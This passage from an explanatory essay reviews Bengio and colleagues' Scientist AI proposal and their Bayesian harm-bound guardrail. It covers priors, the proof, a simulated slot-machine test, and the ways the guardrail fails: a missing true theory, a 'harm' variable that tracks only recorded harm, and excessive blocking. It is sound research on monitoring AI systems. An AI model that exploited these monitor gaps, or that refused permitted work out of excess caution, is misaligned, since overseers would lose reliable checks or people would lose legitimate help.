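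The Scientist AI proposal distinguishes safety relative to Pₙ from safety relative to an all-knowing P\*, and acknowledges that its theorems do not settle whether Pₙ recognises the relevant hazards. The theorem therefore needs an exact posterior as its reference point, but it would hold even if the prior were false. Whether people near the process are safe depends on how close Pₙ is to P\*.

### What a neutral prior could be

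The prior is meant to be "broad and epistemically neutral", and the paper's example is a prior that favours causal models with short descriptions. In the talk, Bengio assumes that somebody supplies "a fairly uninformed flat prior". It is hard to say what "flat" would mean for statements in natural language.

It cannot mean giving every uncertain statement a probability of 0.5. Let A be "it will rain in Montreal tomorrow" and B be "it will rain in Zagreb tomorrow". The Predictor's language also contains "A and B". If all three had a probability of 0.5, then rain in Montreal would make rain in Zagreb certain, since P(B | A) = 0.5/0.5 = 1.

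Another option is to give equal weight to every combination of truth values for a set of basic statements. As with equal weights on all sequences of coin flips, the Predictor could then learn nothing from the data. Even if it had rained in every other town in Quebec, the predicted probability of rain in the last town would still be 0.5.

A prior over causal models cannot be flat, because there are infinitely many models and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. A prior can instead favour models with short descriptions, but its weights then depend on the language used to describe the models, much as the universal prior depends on the choice of machine. If a concept takes 20 fewer bits to express in one language than in another, a model that uses it once gets about a million times as much weight in the first language. Data may eventually outweigh this factor, but perhaps only slowly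 for rare events such as accidents.

The safety argument uses a different kind of neutrality, which requires people to choose P₀ and Dₙ only to describe the world, not for the effects that the resulting Predictor would have. Many priors could meet this standard, so it does not determine which one to choose. An engineer might choose either prior for the industrial process on purely scientific grounds, but the two priors would lead the guardrail to opposite decisions.

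Bengio and colleagues make part of this idea precise with a symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of future outcomes that leaves the past and the prior unchanged. Then

Pₙ(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, Dₙ) / P₀(σx, Dₙ) = P₀(y, x, Dₙ) / P₀(x, Dₙ) = Pₙ(y | x)

If P₀ gives heads and tails equal probability on a future flip, whatever has happened before, exchanging them leaves the prior unchanged, so Pₙ cannot favour either. But if P₀ gives heads a probability of 0.9, the exchange would change the prior, so the condition does not apply. An uneven prior has fewer symmetries, and its posterior still satisfies the condition. In the paper's words, the condition therefore provides neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior".

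The theorems also do not cover someone deliberately choosing a prior or selecting data to steer the posterior towards harm. The researchers do consider that Pₙ might explain the data by a hidden malicious agent, but they argue that Pₙ would then also predict the agent's harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious. This is reasonable if the agent gets substantial weight. But they also expect a broad prior to give little weight to mechanisms capable of complicated harm. If such a mechanism were real, its low prior weight would make the guardrail less cautious until the evidence had accumulated.

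### A bound on harm under the true theory

In an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that an unknown true theory of the world, τ\*, generates the data, and they seek an upper bound on the probability of harm under τ\*.

The researchers compare the problem to consulting a committee on which one unknown member has the correct theory. Suppose nine members put the probability of harm at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, which would be far too low if the tenth member were right. Taking the highest estimate is safe whichever member is right, but it allows one member with an absurd theory to block everything. The researchers therefore consult only members whose theories remain plausible given the data.

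More exactly, they rank a countable set of theories by posterior probability. A theory stays on the list of candidates if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let w₀ be the prior weight of τ\*. If α < δw₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time t and in every context x,

P(harm | τ\*, data, x) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ, data, x) among the candidates

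The observations can depend on one another and their distribution can change over time. The proof follows the posterior probability of the true theory, wₜ. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

1/wₜ₊₁ = (1/wₜ) × m(z)/τ\*(z)

where τ\*(z) is the probability that the true theory gave to z and m(z) is the average probability over all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. Averaging over observations that the true theory can generate gives

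E[1/wₜ₊₁] = (1/wₜ) Σ τ\*(z) m(z)/τ\*(z) = (1/wₜ) Σ m(z) ≤ 1/wₜ

So the expected value of 1/wₜ never rises. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, wₜ never falls below δw₀. In that case, since α is smaller than δw₀, the true theory always stays on the list, and the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

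If the true theory starts with a weight of 1/1000, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never drops below 1/20,000. As with the limit on total log loss, the prior only has to give the true theory some weight, not be correct. A smaller weight, however, makes the list longer and the guardrail more cautious.

A simpler result holds for independent observations from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives an upper limit on the real probability of harm. The proof uses Doob's theorem and does not establish how much data is enough.

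The researchers tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever's average reward depended on its known features and on a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s. If a reward exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The simulation drew the hidden list uniformly from the 1,024 possibilities, and the agent's prior was also uniform, so the prior was true in the sense that it matched how often each list would be drawn.

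Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail with α near zero blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior predictive probability of harm. The theorem guarantees that the limit holds at least 1 − 1024α of the time. This is about 90% for α = 0.0001, but the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1024.

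The two approaches differ more when the data cannot distinguish between theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when instruments record it. As long as the instruments work, both theories fit the data equally well, so the data don't change their prior odds. Suppose an action would then disable the instruments and cause harm. If the recording theory has 99% of the weight, the average probability of harm is 1%. With a small enough α, however, both theories stay on the list, and the highest estimate is 100%.

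### Objections to the true-theory condition

The bound can fail if the true theory is not among those considered. Suppose heads would cause harm, the coin is fair, and the only two theories give heads a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior weight. After 100 flips, there is a 38% chance that tails lead by at least four. The odds in favour of the first theory are then at least 256 to 1, so with α set to 0.01, the second theory drops off the list. The guardrail then puts the upper limit on the probability of harm at 0.2, when the real probability is 0.5.

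*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models, makes a broader objection that still deserves an answer. To know that the bound applies, someone would have to check that the set of theories contains an accurate model of everything relevant to harm. This amounts to checking the system's world model, which was the original safety problem.

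The objection is right that the theorem cannot prove its own assumption, but the reasoning is not entirely circular, because someone can define a set of theories broad enough to include the truth without knowing which one is true. *Safety from Honesty* does this by allowing causal models of any length in words, mathematics or code. The researchers argue that these would include every known scientific model, based on the Church–Turing thesis, which is roughly the claim that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

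A set of theories this broad gives the true theory a very small prior weight. If describing the true theory took 1,000 bits, its weight under a prior that halves with every bit would be about 10⁻³⁰¹. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below 5 × 10⁻³⁰³, and any theory with a posterior probability above α would stay on the list. The guardrail might then block almost everything until the data had ruled out a vast number of alarming theories. A smaller set would give a more useful limit but would be more likely to leave out the true theory.

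A real system would also have to approximate the posterior. One co-author introduced the harm bound in an Alignment Forum post, also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and agreed that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part. The co-author describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is weaker than a formal proof of safety. The paper's open problems include excessive caution, approximation errors and the difficulty of working with complete theories of the world. One suggestion is to find bounds that need only partial explanations, so that a single theory might not have to be correct about everything.

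Another forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, doubts that a system could learn the right causal model without acting. Suppose half of a population takes a supplement, and 10% of those who take it fall ill compared with 20% of the rest. If the supplement prevents illness, giving it to everyone would reduce the overall rate from 15% to 10%. If it has no effect and healthier people are more likely to take it, the rate would stay at 15%. More records of the same kind would leave the prior odds between these explanations unchanged. A commenter replies that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally come before effects. The Predictor's data would also include the results of past experiments, which could settle many such questions, though not untested ones.

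A statement might also come to mean something else inside the Predictor. For instance, a variable labelled "harm" might track only recorded harm. In the talk, Bengio says that there are arguments against this happening, but that they cannot completely rule it out. He suggests testing for it by comparing how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use statements. *Safety from Honesty* relies on connections between statements to keep their meanings fixed, since a claim has to be consistent with its paraphrases, its implications and any relevant measurements. These connections would not separate harm from recorded harm if the two had always coincided in the data. The Predictor could then match its posterior exactly and still give the probability of recorded harm when people meant to ask about harm.
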